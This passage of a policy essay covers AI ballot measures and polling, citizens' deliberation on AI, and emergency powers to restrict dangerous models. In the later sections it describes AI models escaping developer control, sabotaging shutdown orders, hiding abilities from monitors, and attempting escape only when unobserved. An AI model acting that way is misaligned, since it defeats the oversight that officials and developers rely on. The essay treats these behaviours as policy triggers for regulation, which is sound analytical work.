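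Christopher Achen replied to Converse in 1975 that vague questions cause much of the instability, since a person with a steady opinion may read the same words differently on different days. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined decades of American polls and found that overall public opinion was mostly stable, because individual errors tend to cancel out, and that it usually changed for understandable reasons. The similar results from Pew in February (63%) and AP-NORC in September (64%) fit their view, especially since researchers' warnings about extinction had dominated the news in the weeks before the later poll.

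But errors in poll answers don't cancel out when a question's wording pushes everyone the same way, which is more likely on technical questions. Most people can judge whether they want AI to stay under human control, but few have had reason to think about how much computing power should trigger a safety test.

### Background checks in Nevada and Maine

Support can also shrink when a popular idea becomes a legal text. For years, national polls found that more than 80% of Americans wanted background checks on all gun buyers, including those buying from private sellers. In November 2016, Nevada approved a measure to require them by fewer than 10,000 votes out of about 1.1 million, and Maine rejected a similar one, with about 48% in favour. Supporters outspent opponents in both states, so campaign spending is a poor explanation for the gap between the polls and the votes.

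Some of the difference arose because many people in these states own guns. But the measures also covered many loans and gifts as well as sales, a detail the polls had left out, and opponents warned that a hunter could break the law by lending a friend a rifle. Opponents of background checks also tend to care more about guns than supporters do. Political scientists call how much an issue matters to voters its salience, and a poll that records only which side people take does not measure it.

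Nevada's measure passed narrowly, then had no effect for three years. It required the FBI to carry out the background checks, the FBI refused, and the state's attorney general declared the law unenforceable. In 2019 the legislature passed a workable way to achieve the aim voters had approved.

These two votes may not be typical of popular proposals, since Washington State passed universal background checks in 2014 with 59% of the vote. But that was still more than 20 points below support in national polls, and a drop of that size would defeat an AI measure that started at 64%.

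### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

The United States has no national referendums, so the closest test of opinion on AI was the midterm election of 3 November 2026. Democrats won at least 258 House seats, their largest majority since the 1992 election, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They will also have 56 Senate seats, including two members who sit with the party, according to the Associated Press count reported in Hanson's *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026).

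AI was a visible issue in the campaign. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans.

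Estimates of how many votes this moved depend on how the pollster asked the question. Most of the figures below come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which reviews the exit polls and an OpenAI-funded TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters. The last comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), which quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

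| Survey | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, asked directly how much | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced them "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, asked first whether they had any influence | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced them | 33% |
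| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |

TrueDot's two middle figures are the most useful because the firm randomly assigned people to the two versions. Letting people first answer that data centres had made no difference lowered the share by 24 points. NBC's 56% probably has the same problem. About nine in ten voters in that poll also called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors, so voters gave those ratings readily.

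Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) defends the opposite view. It points out that 3% is a lot for an issue hardly anyone would have named in 2024, and that people who worry about prices may be thinking of their electricity bills. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) also credits the issue with helping Democrats. But Reason concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, reducing the Democrats' advantage. If that is right, many voters had no real choice on the issue, and the result can't show which policy they preferred.

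The issue of AI probably helped some Democrats in close races, but voters did not elect this Congress mainly to regulate AI. They may still welcome action on it, even if it decided few votes. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The new Democratic majority can't override a presidential veto alone. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need at least 32 Republicans in the House, if their total there stays at 258, and at least 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. Trump won in 2024, and both he and the new Congress can claim to speak for the voters, though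 Dahl's argument counts against both claims.

### Forty-six of forty-seven

The local results were much clearer. Lundry, who built a website to track local measures on data centres, counted 47 on 3 November and found that the side wanting restrictions had won 46. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia, counted only 41 that day, with the restrictive side winning 40. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, also gives 41. Ballotpedia adds six votes from earlier in 2026, all won by the restrictive side, so its total is also 46 out of 47, but from a different set of votes.

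Voters passed fewer than 46 restrictions, however. In Ballotpedia's count for 3 November, they approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Nine of those 40 results were non-binding. The binding measures ranged from complete bans to a rule in Perry, Ohio, that requires developers seeking certain tax breaks to provide financial guarantees. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

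By Lundry's figures, about 260,000 people voted on these measures, and 73% of the votes went to the restrictive side. Those voters equal roughly a quarter of 1% of turnout in a typical recent midterm, and they lived in places where somebody had cared enough to get the question onto the ballot. Still, opposition was common elsewhere. Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed having one in their area, even though they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

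### From a data centre to a pause

Some politicians want to go much further than local limits. Bernie Sanders, who told the Senate in December that AI was a national emergency, wants to pause development of advanced AI. Could he cite the ballot measures as support?

Places that held a vote had an unusually good claim to a mandate on the question put to voters. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in four decisions. Voters could examine the site and the decisions before overturning all four by about 80%, so they knew what they were choosing, and the result bound the council.

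But the people who opposed data centres weren't choosing a pause on AI. A town controls how people use its land, but not what a company trains elsewhere. A developer turned away from Wilmington can build in another county, and the rejected data centre might have run films and navigation apps rather than AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still vote against a data centre because of its effect on their electricity bill. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harm from AI.

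Opposition to data centres also weakens with distance. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which 65% of New Jersey voters opposed them in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state as a whole. On data centres nationally, the question most relevant to a pause because a pause is a national policy, voters split 40% to 40%.

Some evidence suggests a closer connection. According to Mills, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that wider anxiety about AI had affected how people saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard more anger about a world that seemed to be slipping out of people's control than about any particular use of AI. But he was wary of reading a national mandate into the results, because some regions want the investment.

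The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group that favours AI regulation, found in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that 57% of voters supported banning local data centres, but that this fell to 38% when the survey offered AI safety standards as an alternative. Only 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. About a third of the ban's supporters therefore seem to have backed it as a substitute for standards, which no ballot offered them. This is a reason for Congress to consider standards, but it weakens the case for treating local votes as support for a pause, since these people preferred a milder option when they had one.

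### When lobbying keeps a policy off the ballot

Requiring an electoral mandate can be unfair to the majority. Voters can choose between policies only if candidates offer different ones, and an industry with enough money can discourage both parties from offering what most people want. Leading the Future, the political network that Greg Brockman helps fund, supported candidates from both parties in 2026. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told Mills's webinar audience that AI companies would "play both sides of the aisle as much as possible". If they succeed in keeping both parties from offering regulation, it would be circular to object that the public never voted for it.

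Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a consumer group that campaigns against the power of large companies, finds "strong and consistent demand" for a crackdown among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The evidence for this agreement is good. Public Citizen breaks Gallup's 80% down into 88% of Democrats and 79% each of Republicans and independents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65%, including majorities in both parties and among independents, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards.

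Political scientists have reasons to take such majorities seriously. Sidney Verba argued in his 1995 presidential address to the American Political Science Association that surveys represent citizens more equally than other kinds of participation, because a good sample gives the same weight to people who never donate or write to Congress as to those who do. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government action on 1,779 policy questions and found that ordinary citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect once they accounted for the wishes of the wealthy and organised interest groups. Critics replied that ordinary and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, which makes it hard to separate the influence of the two groups.

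Besides lobbying, AI regulation is held up by disagreement in Congress over what the standards should be, which a poll showing that supporters of both parties want "standards" doesn't capture. But when a majority has lasted for months and includes most supporters of both parties, legislators who refuse even to hold a vote owe the public an explanation. The majority's claim is on Congress, and a president doesn't gain a mandate to act just because Congress has ignored it. This president also opposes most of what the majority wants.

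### Aims, limits and instruments

Polls are most useful when people can understand the options without technical knowledge. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes close to offering stated options because it gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices that included the arguments against regulation. The survey was conducted in June 2026 and had a margin of error of 4.2 points. The table also includes two choices from the longer report on the same survey.

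| More popular option | Less popular option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Safety standards | A ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban | No regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| Standards led by the government | Standards led by companies | 62% to 24% |

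Voters preferred safety standards to both a ban and no regulation when they compared the options in pairs, so standards did not win merely because opponents were split between the other two. However, a campaign group chose the questions, and "standards" is an attractive middle option partly because respondents can imagine whatever rules they like. The gun measures lost support when supporters had to write the rules down.

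Polls can support a broad aim, such as keeping AI under human control. Very large majorities favour this in several surveys with different sponsors, and people don't need to understand how a model works to hold the view.

Polls can also limit what a government may reasonably claim the public accepts. Only 8% of respondents chose no regulation, and only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules. Trump's order against state AI laws and the White House accord, which gives the government no role, both go against these majorities. An administration may still think such policies wise, but it can't say that voters asked for them. Supporters of a permanent ban can't claim that either, since respondents preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems by three to one. They have a better case for a temporary halt if the only alternative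 is no rules.

The specific terms of a regulation need a source of authority other than polls. The 65% who want required review have not chosen between Warner's 45 days of government access and the 30 days in Trump's order, or decided who may block a model and how its developer can appeal. Most people would answer if a pollster asked about these details. But their answers might well change after a few days of studying the evidence and talking with people who disagree, so they are a weak basis for a rule that companies must obey.

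## Can public deliberation be done in weeks?

A government can fit a short public deliberation into weeks, but people who don't take part seem to care more about whether it acts on the result. Taiwan and Ireland have both held mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen by lot who study an issue, discuss it and give their conclusions. In March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon discussing AI online, less than seven weeks after the organisers' expert advisers had met to prepare the discussion. Ireland's assembly on abortion took almost a year from the parliamentary vote that created it to its report.

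### How a mini-public works

Most mini-publics have five steps:

1. Organisers invite a large random sample of people. From those who accept, they choose a group that matches the population in age, sex and region.
2. They write a briefing with arguments for and against each option, and ask outside experts to check its balance.
3. Members discuss the options in small groups, with a moderator who makes sure everyone can speak.
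4. The groups choose questions for a panel of experts, who answer in front of all the members.
5. Members vote on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, they instead answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, so they don't have to agree on a text.

The times in the table are rough estimates, based mainly on Taiwan's event for the short form and Ireland's for the long one.

| Step | One-day online poll | Full citizens' assembly |
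|---|---|---|
| Selection by lot | 2 to 4 weeks | 2 to 3 months |
| Balanced briefing | 4 to 6 weeks, alongside selection | 2 to 3 months, with additions between meetings |
| Small groups | 2 to 3 hours | Several weekends |
| Questions to experts | 1 to 2 hours | Part of most weekends |
| Final vote or questionnaire | Under an hour | One weekend |
| Report | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 to 2 months |
| Total | 5 to 9 weeks | 6 to 12 months |

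The OECD advises that members of a deliberative panel should normally meet for at least four full days. An afternoon is long enough to find out which options people prefer once they have heard the arguments, but too short for them to write rules of their own.

### Taiwan's afternoon on AI

In early 2024, Taiwanese users of Facebook and YouTube saw advertisements in which AI-made copies of famous people recommended fraudulent investments. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then headed by Audrey Tang, commissioned a deliberative poll. Its official subject was the broader question of how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", meaning the accuracy and reliability of what people see online.

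*Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes a deliberative poll. Seven experts advised on the reading material on 6 February. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. On 23 March, 447 people met in 44 online groups, 12 of them for people who worked in digital jobs. Each group proposed two questions for the experts, and 436 people completed both questionnaires, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024).

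| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are fixed | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

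Participants became more aware of both the benefits and the harms of AI. Most proposals lost a few points of support but kept large majorities. The exception was disclosure of algorithms, where support fell from 83% to 56% in one afternoon. Participants may have heard that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection, although the ministry gives no reason for the change. A legislator who had relied on an ordinary poll would have overestimated how many people wanted the rule after discussing it.

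The participants were not very typical, however. Fewer than 1% of the people texted gave a valid reply. About 88% of participants had a college degree, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, though the organisers had aimed for 54%.

Tang says that more than 85% of the assembly's participants were happy with a bundle of measures, the others could live with it, and a new law regulated the advertisements two months later. The official dates show a slower process. The cabinet approved a draft anti-fraud bill on 9 May, 47 days after the assembly, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* records that the legislature passed it in July and that it came into force on the 31st. That was 130 days after the assembly, which is still very fast.

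The assembly probably helped the law pass, but didn't start it. The cabinet had been running an anti-fraud programme since July 2022. The ministry lists support for separate proposals but no vote on them as a package, and says the draft bill was in line with what the public wanted. The bill did require advertisers to disclose deepfakes. It also had few opponents. Taipei Times (2024) noted that legislators passed the anti-fraud bills "without much debate" and took this as a sign of consensus. Tang says deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. If so, the law was probably a success, but we still wouldn't know whether Taiwan needed an assembly to pass it.

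### Ireland's assembly on abortion

Ireland used a mini-public to consider abortion, which had divided the country for decades. Since 1983 its constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out nearly all abortions. In July 2016 parliament voted to create a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members, chaired by a judge. It spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. The members heard doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision, and the public sent in more than 12,000 submissions.

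In the final votes, 64% of members favoured allowing abortion for any reason, and most of them wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations until December 2017. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. The new abortion law followed that December, 29 months after parliament created the assembly.

The assembly's own discussions took only five of those months. Politicians and campaigners used most of the rest, which gave the whole country time to argue about what 99 people had recommended. The main medical and moral arguments changed little in the meantime, whereas a particular AI model would be obsolete before the vote if a country spent 29 months deciding whether to allow it.

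### Deliberations on AI since 2025

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which worked on the Taiwanese event, has since run several deliberations on AI. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the rules in Colorado's AI Act. Another 340 people formed control groups, which help researchers separate the effects of discussion from those of news that reaches everyone. Taiwan's ministry, by contrast, reported only how participants' answers changed. But the American deliberation came 17 months after Colorado's governor signed the Act.

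A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. The partners included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if an agent needed the user's approval before completing an action.

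Deliberation can also bring groups closer together. In an earlier Meta forum on chatbots, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the views of AI users and non-users generally moved towards each other. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed in discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinion would shift. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but no stronger when their arguments were new. This is encouraging for short events, which leave little time to come up with new arguments.

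Governments have been slower. California opened an online consultation on AI to all residents in May 2026 and published the results on 13 October, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). Holding AI companies accountable for harm was among the most popular ideas, but participants chose to take part, so the results may mostly reflect people who already cared about AI. A European Union panel of about 150 citizens took three months to produce 23 recommendations on protecting democracy (AiSeek, *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience*, 2026).

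### How much time AI can save

AI already does some of the work of running public deliberations. Stanford's platform gave the Taiwanese participants turns to speak, encouraged quiet members and transcribed the discussion, so the organisers didn't have to train 44 moderators.

Language models can also summarise what people want and draft the policy text. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested this on rules for AI assistants, including how they should handle medical advice. Members of the public gave their views and rated other people's. Software picked out points that people from different groups agreed on, and GPT-4 turned those points into policy clauses. Experts and the public then revised the draft before a final vote. The process took two weeks and involved more than 1,500 Americans.

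The best-known test of AI mediation is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a 2024 study of a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. It works in four stages:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects a winner as if the members had voted.
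3. The members criticise that statement.
4. The system writes a new version that takes their criticisms into account.

In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants chose the system's statements over those of human mediators 56% of the time in the main comparison. But the participants never spoke to each other, and the system did not fact-check their claims. The study shows that AI can write a good compromise quickly, which is only part of what a mini-public does.

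In a more recent experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals directly with six leading models. Their opinions shifted substantially and tended to move in the same direction as those of people who had attended deliberative polls. This suggests that talking with a model could supply some of the learning that normally takes an afternoon. Using a model this way would be riskier when the question is how to regulate the company that made it.

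Some newer tools save even more of people's time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes Habermolt, in which an AI agent learns a user's views and argues for them in online debates. Users can read and correct what their agent wrote. But people who send an agent may learn little from the other side, and much of the point of deliberation is for people to change their minds after hearing others.

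Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes consulting the public in stages. AI companies would first consult their users worldwide through chatbots and produce a draft statement within months. Live online deliberation would then improve the draft, and citizens' assemblies would revise or replace it over several years if time allowed. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in a week. Landemore admits that a document based on such consultations would have "limited legitimacy", because chatbot users may not be representative and the models have unusual values. Her plan would produce a draft quickly, but for the first few months AI companies would be running the consultation about their own products.

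### Do people who weren't there accept the result?

Even a large mini-public leaves out almost everyone, so its effect on perceived legitimacy depends on people who only hear about it. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested this with 1,309 people in Ireland. Each read about an imaginary political decision that went against their stated preference, because people who get their way tend to accept a decision however it was made. The experiment varied whether a mini-public had discussed the issue, whether the final decision followed its recommendation, and whether parliament or a referendum made it.

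People thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept losing, when a mini-public had taken part. But this benefit was largely limited to cases where the final decision followed the mini-public's advice. Whether politicians or voters overruled the advice made no difference. The benefit was mainly among people with low trust in politics, who are probably also the most likely to resent an order from a distant agency.

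Ignoring a mini-public's advice may do harm. Van Dijk and Lefevere's *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, which reports an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium, found that a mini-public tended to raise political support if the government fully adopted its recommendations. If the government didn't adopt them, support was lower than if it had held no mini-public. A government that is unsure whether it will adopt the recommendations might therefore do better not to hold one.

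It also matters who takes part. In 2019, researchers in Northern Ireland held a one-day mini-public with 49 people on the region's constitutional future, then surveyed 1,018 others. People who saw the participants as similar to themselves, and politicians as different, were more likely to consider mini-publics legitimate. In a dispute over AI and factory jobs, Taiwan's highly educated group would therefore be a problem, since factory workers may not see its members as similar to themselves. Selection by lot may matter less than its supporters hope, though. Jacobs and Kaufmann's *The right kind of participation?* found that people considered a process with a mini-public more legitimate than one with no public participation, but no more legitimate than one open to anyone who wanted to join. If that holds for AI, California's open consultation could seem as legitimate as a carefully drawn sample,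 even if it is a worse guide to what the public thinks.

### How much power to hand over

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) classifies such processes by how much power the usual decision-maker gives up. Its six Democracy Levels apply to companies as well as governments.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because a company or official decides alone |
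| L1 | It gives advice, on a question the decision-maker chose |
| L2 | It writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the decision-maker amends or vetoes it by rules set in advance |
| L3 | It makes a binding decision that nobody can veto, provided it is feasible |
| L4 | It makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as a plan to release a new model |
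| L5 | It also decides when and how democratic processes are used, within a system of checks and balances |

Taiwan's poll, the Stanford forums and California's consultation were all at L1. The Irish assembly was too, since parliament could have ignored it, although the referendum that followed was binding. President Emmanuel Macron promised something closer to L2 when he said he would pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter". His government then rejected 53% of them and changed or weakened another 37%, according to figures cited by Germann and colleagues.

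A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to a process with uninformed or unrepresentative members can lock in a bad decision. They assess the quality of a process separately from its level, including whether its members have good information, whether it can resist manipulation and whether outsiders can follow it. An afternoon of online deliberation might be enough for L1, but a rule that companies must obey needs more than that.

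### Who sets the question?

Whoever writes the questions can leave out the answer they least want. Three of the four questions in Taiwan asked how large platforms should use AI, which assumed that they should use it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions, "How should AI agents be used?" and one about where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should wait before releasing agents.

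*Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues more broadly that legitimacy requires citizens to demand reasons from the government, and that mini-publics can weaken that demand because they can serve the authorities. This seems too pessimistic about Ireland, where the assembly went further than many politicians had expected. But it is a fair warning about forums that companies organise on their own products, with no obligation to follow the results.

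Having only a few weeks makes the problem worse, because the organisers will probably have to choose the questions themselves, and members will have little chance to reject them.

### Can a few hundred people authorise a law?

If Taiwan's 436 respondents had been a perfect random sample, the margin of error would have been about 4.7 points, small enough for most purposes. But accuracy doesn't give the participants authority, since nobody elected them and voters can't remove them. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that other citizens have no good reason to defer to a mini-public, because its members change their minds based on what they learned while everyone else still holds their earlier opinions.

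Defenders can reply that people trust juries and scientific panels without repeating their work, which is a reason to take a mini-public's advice seriously. But juries have power because a law gives it to them. A legislature could similarly give a mini-public a defined power over AI in advance. Without such a law, its recommendations need a parliamentary vote or a referendum before they bind anyone. Ireland held both, which is one reason its process took so long.

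The gap is even larger for decisions that affect the whole world. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that rivals would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and that such trust requires verification and a witness everyone finds credible. An assembly chosen at random from the world's population might be a more credible witness than the US or Chinese government, but it could not force either to comply.

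### When the evidence changes

If the US government had called a deliberation on 1 September 2026 and worked at Taiwan's pace, the participants would have met on 17 October. Between those dates, Dario Amodei called for slower progress, with the support of OpenAI's Sam Altman, and company leaders signed the White House accord. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman revealed an investigation into several of the companies that had signed. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that President Trump appointed him to a new AI task force days later. The organisers would have had to rewrite their briefing several times.

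The participants could still have discussed how much risk the public should accept or who should be able to stop a model, because those questions don't depend on the latest news. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the work on this basis. Assemblies would decide what society values, set limits on emergency action in advance, and later review whether officials kept to them. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, which need quick answers and may involve information too dangerous to share.

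A decision can also have an expiry date. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a mini-public's ruling could bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular test. Taiwan revised its anti-fraud law through the ordinary legislature in December 2025, raising penalties and lowering the threshold for serious fraud (Taipei Times, 2025). The revision came 17 months after the law took effect, which would be too slow for rules tied to what a particular model can do.

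Amazon's warning came a day before the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which was too little time for a mini-public to meet. A mini-public held that spring could have recommended how much evidence officials should need before they switch off a model that the public uses, though it could not have judged the jailbreak itself.

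## Which safeguards make a fast measure more legitimate?

Officials who have one day to stop an AI model can't consult the public first, but a legislature can decide beforehand what they may do and what must happen afterward. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 lacked nearly every safeguard that lawyers usually recommend, so it is a useful case for examining what each would have changed.

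### Authority granted in advance

A law passed before a crisis removes doubt about whether an official had the power to act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) listed powers that a government might stretch to cover AI. It ranked export controls among the more promising, but concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. Two years later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic's models, and no court decided whether the law covered the models.

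The power to act quickly is clearer in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft immediately by emergency order. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people. Critics complained that it had acted later than China and the European Union, but hardly anyone doubted its authority to ground the plane.

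A new emergency power reduces abuse only if it replaces the old ones. Officials may abuse any power they have, and presidents have used the National Emergencies Act to keep dozens of emergencies going for years. But officials also acted in June without a law written for AI, using a vaguer one written for other purposes. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's July bill, published by the office of Rep. Trahan, would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction made on that ground. An administration could still try to get around the clause by giving a different reason, such as foreign access.

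In September 2026, no such law was close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### Published triggers

A published trigger is meant to stop officials from choosing their targets arbitrarily. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm would also have to come about in one of three ways, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

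- The model helps someone develop or release a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the help isn't publicly available elsewhere.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's kill-switch bill covers smaller incidents. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage, along with sabotaging a shutdown instruction and hiding an ability from monitors. The Homeland Security secretary would decide when to intervene after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*).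 Defying a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

With a trigger, officials in the dispute over Fable 5 would have had to argue about the likely damage, and Anthropic's alleged "lack of seriousness" would have been irrelevant. The trigger wouldn't have settled the dispute, though. If the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, as David Sacks said, it might have met the billion-dollar test, but on Anthropic's account it wouldn't have come close.

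Germany used a numerical trigger during the pandemic. In April 2021 its parliament passed an "emergency brake" that imposed curfews and other restrictions in any district where the weekly count of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The restrictions ended automatically when infections fell, and the law itself expired on 30 June. The Constitutional Court upheld its main parts that November. People could see from the published figures why their district was under curfew. AI has no equivalent of the infection count, so a regulator would depend more on test results and companies' reports.

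Companies can game such reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the FRONTIER Act, discusses a rule requiring developers to report every time a model escapes their control. A developer could reduce its reports by training models not to try to escape, or by training them, perhaps unintentionally, to try only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see the same fall in reports either way. The bill partly addresses this by also requiring reports when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

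A legislature can make gaming the rules less rewarding by setting a low threshold for opening an investigation and a high one for restricting a model. An agency could then investigate a suspicious lack of reports, but it would still need evidence of danger before restricting a model.

### A dangerous model, day by day

Martijn Rasser's July 2026 proposal combines most of these safeguards. Rasser wants Congress to create an independent review agency, with CAISI, the government's AI testing office, as its technical core. He also wants Congress to write a separate, narrow emergency power. The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, it could carry out a 72-hour review and issue a temporary order. The agency would then need independent validation and a written determination within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline,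 the order would lapse.

Suppose Congress has passed this law, and a university laboratory finds a way of wording questions that gets a public model to help make a virus more dangerous. The deadlines in the table come from Rasser, and the other steps are one way to meet them. The table assumes the 30 days start with the order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The laboratory sends the agency its prompts. The agency judges the threat credible and acute, starts the 72-hour review and tells the developer. The model stays online unless the developer pauses it. |
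| 1 | Testers repeat the prompts and compare the answers with results from the model's review before release. |
| 2 | Testers try the same prompts on rival models. Biologists judge how much the answers would help an attacker, and the developer responds. |
| 3 (Thursday) | The agency confirms the danger. It orders the developer to limit detailed biology answers to vetted users, and gives brief reasons. |
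| 4 to 14 | An accredited outside evaluator repeats the tests. The developer builds a new filter and can challenge the order in court. |
| 15 to 32 | The evaluator reports on the original finding, and the agency tests the filter. |
| 33 | The agency issues its written determination, or the order lapses. |

Rasser proposes four remedies of increasing strictness, from which the agency could choose on day 3. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch. If the technique moderately increased what malicious users could do, the agency could require narrower access and closer logging. If it bypassed the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the agency could impose temporary restrictions. An acute threat would call for an emergency order. These graduated remedies are meant to prevent overreaction. In June, Lutnick took two weeks to reach a middle option for Mythos 5.

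The timetable has some weaknesses. In June 2026 it would have left Fable 5 online until about Sunday the 14th, while the actual order took it down on Friday night. Three days is a long time if a model is giving out a usable weapon, so Congress might add a power to freeze access during the review. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough for the review because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

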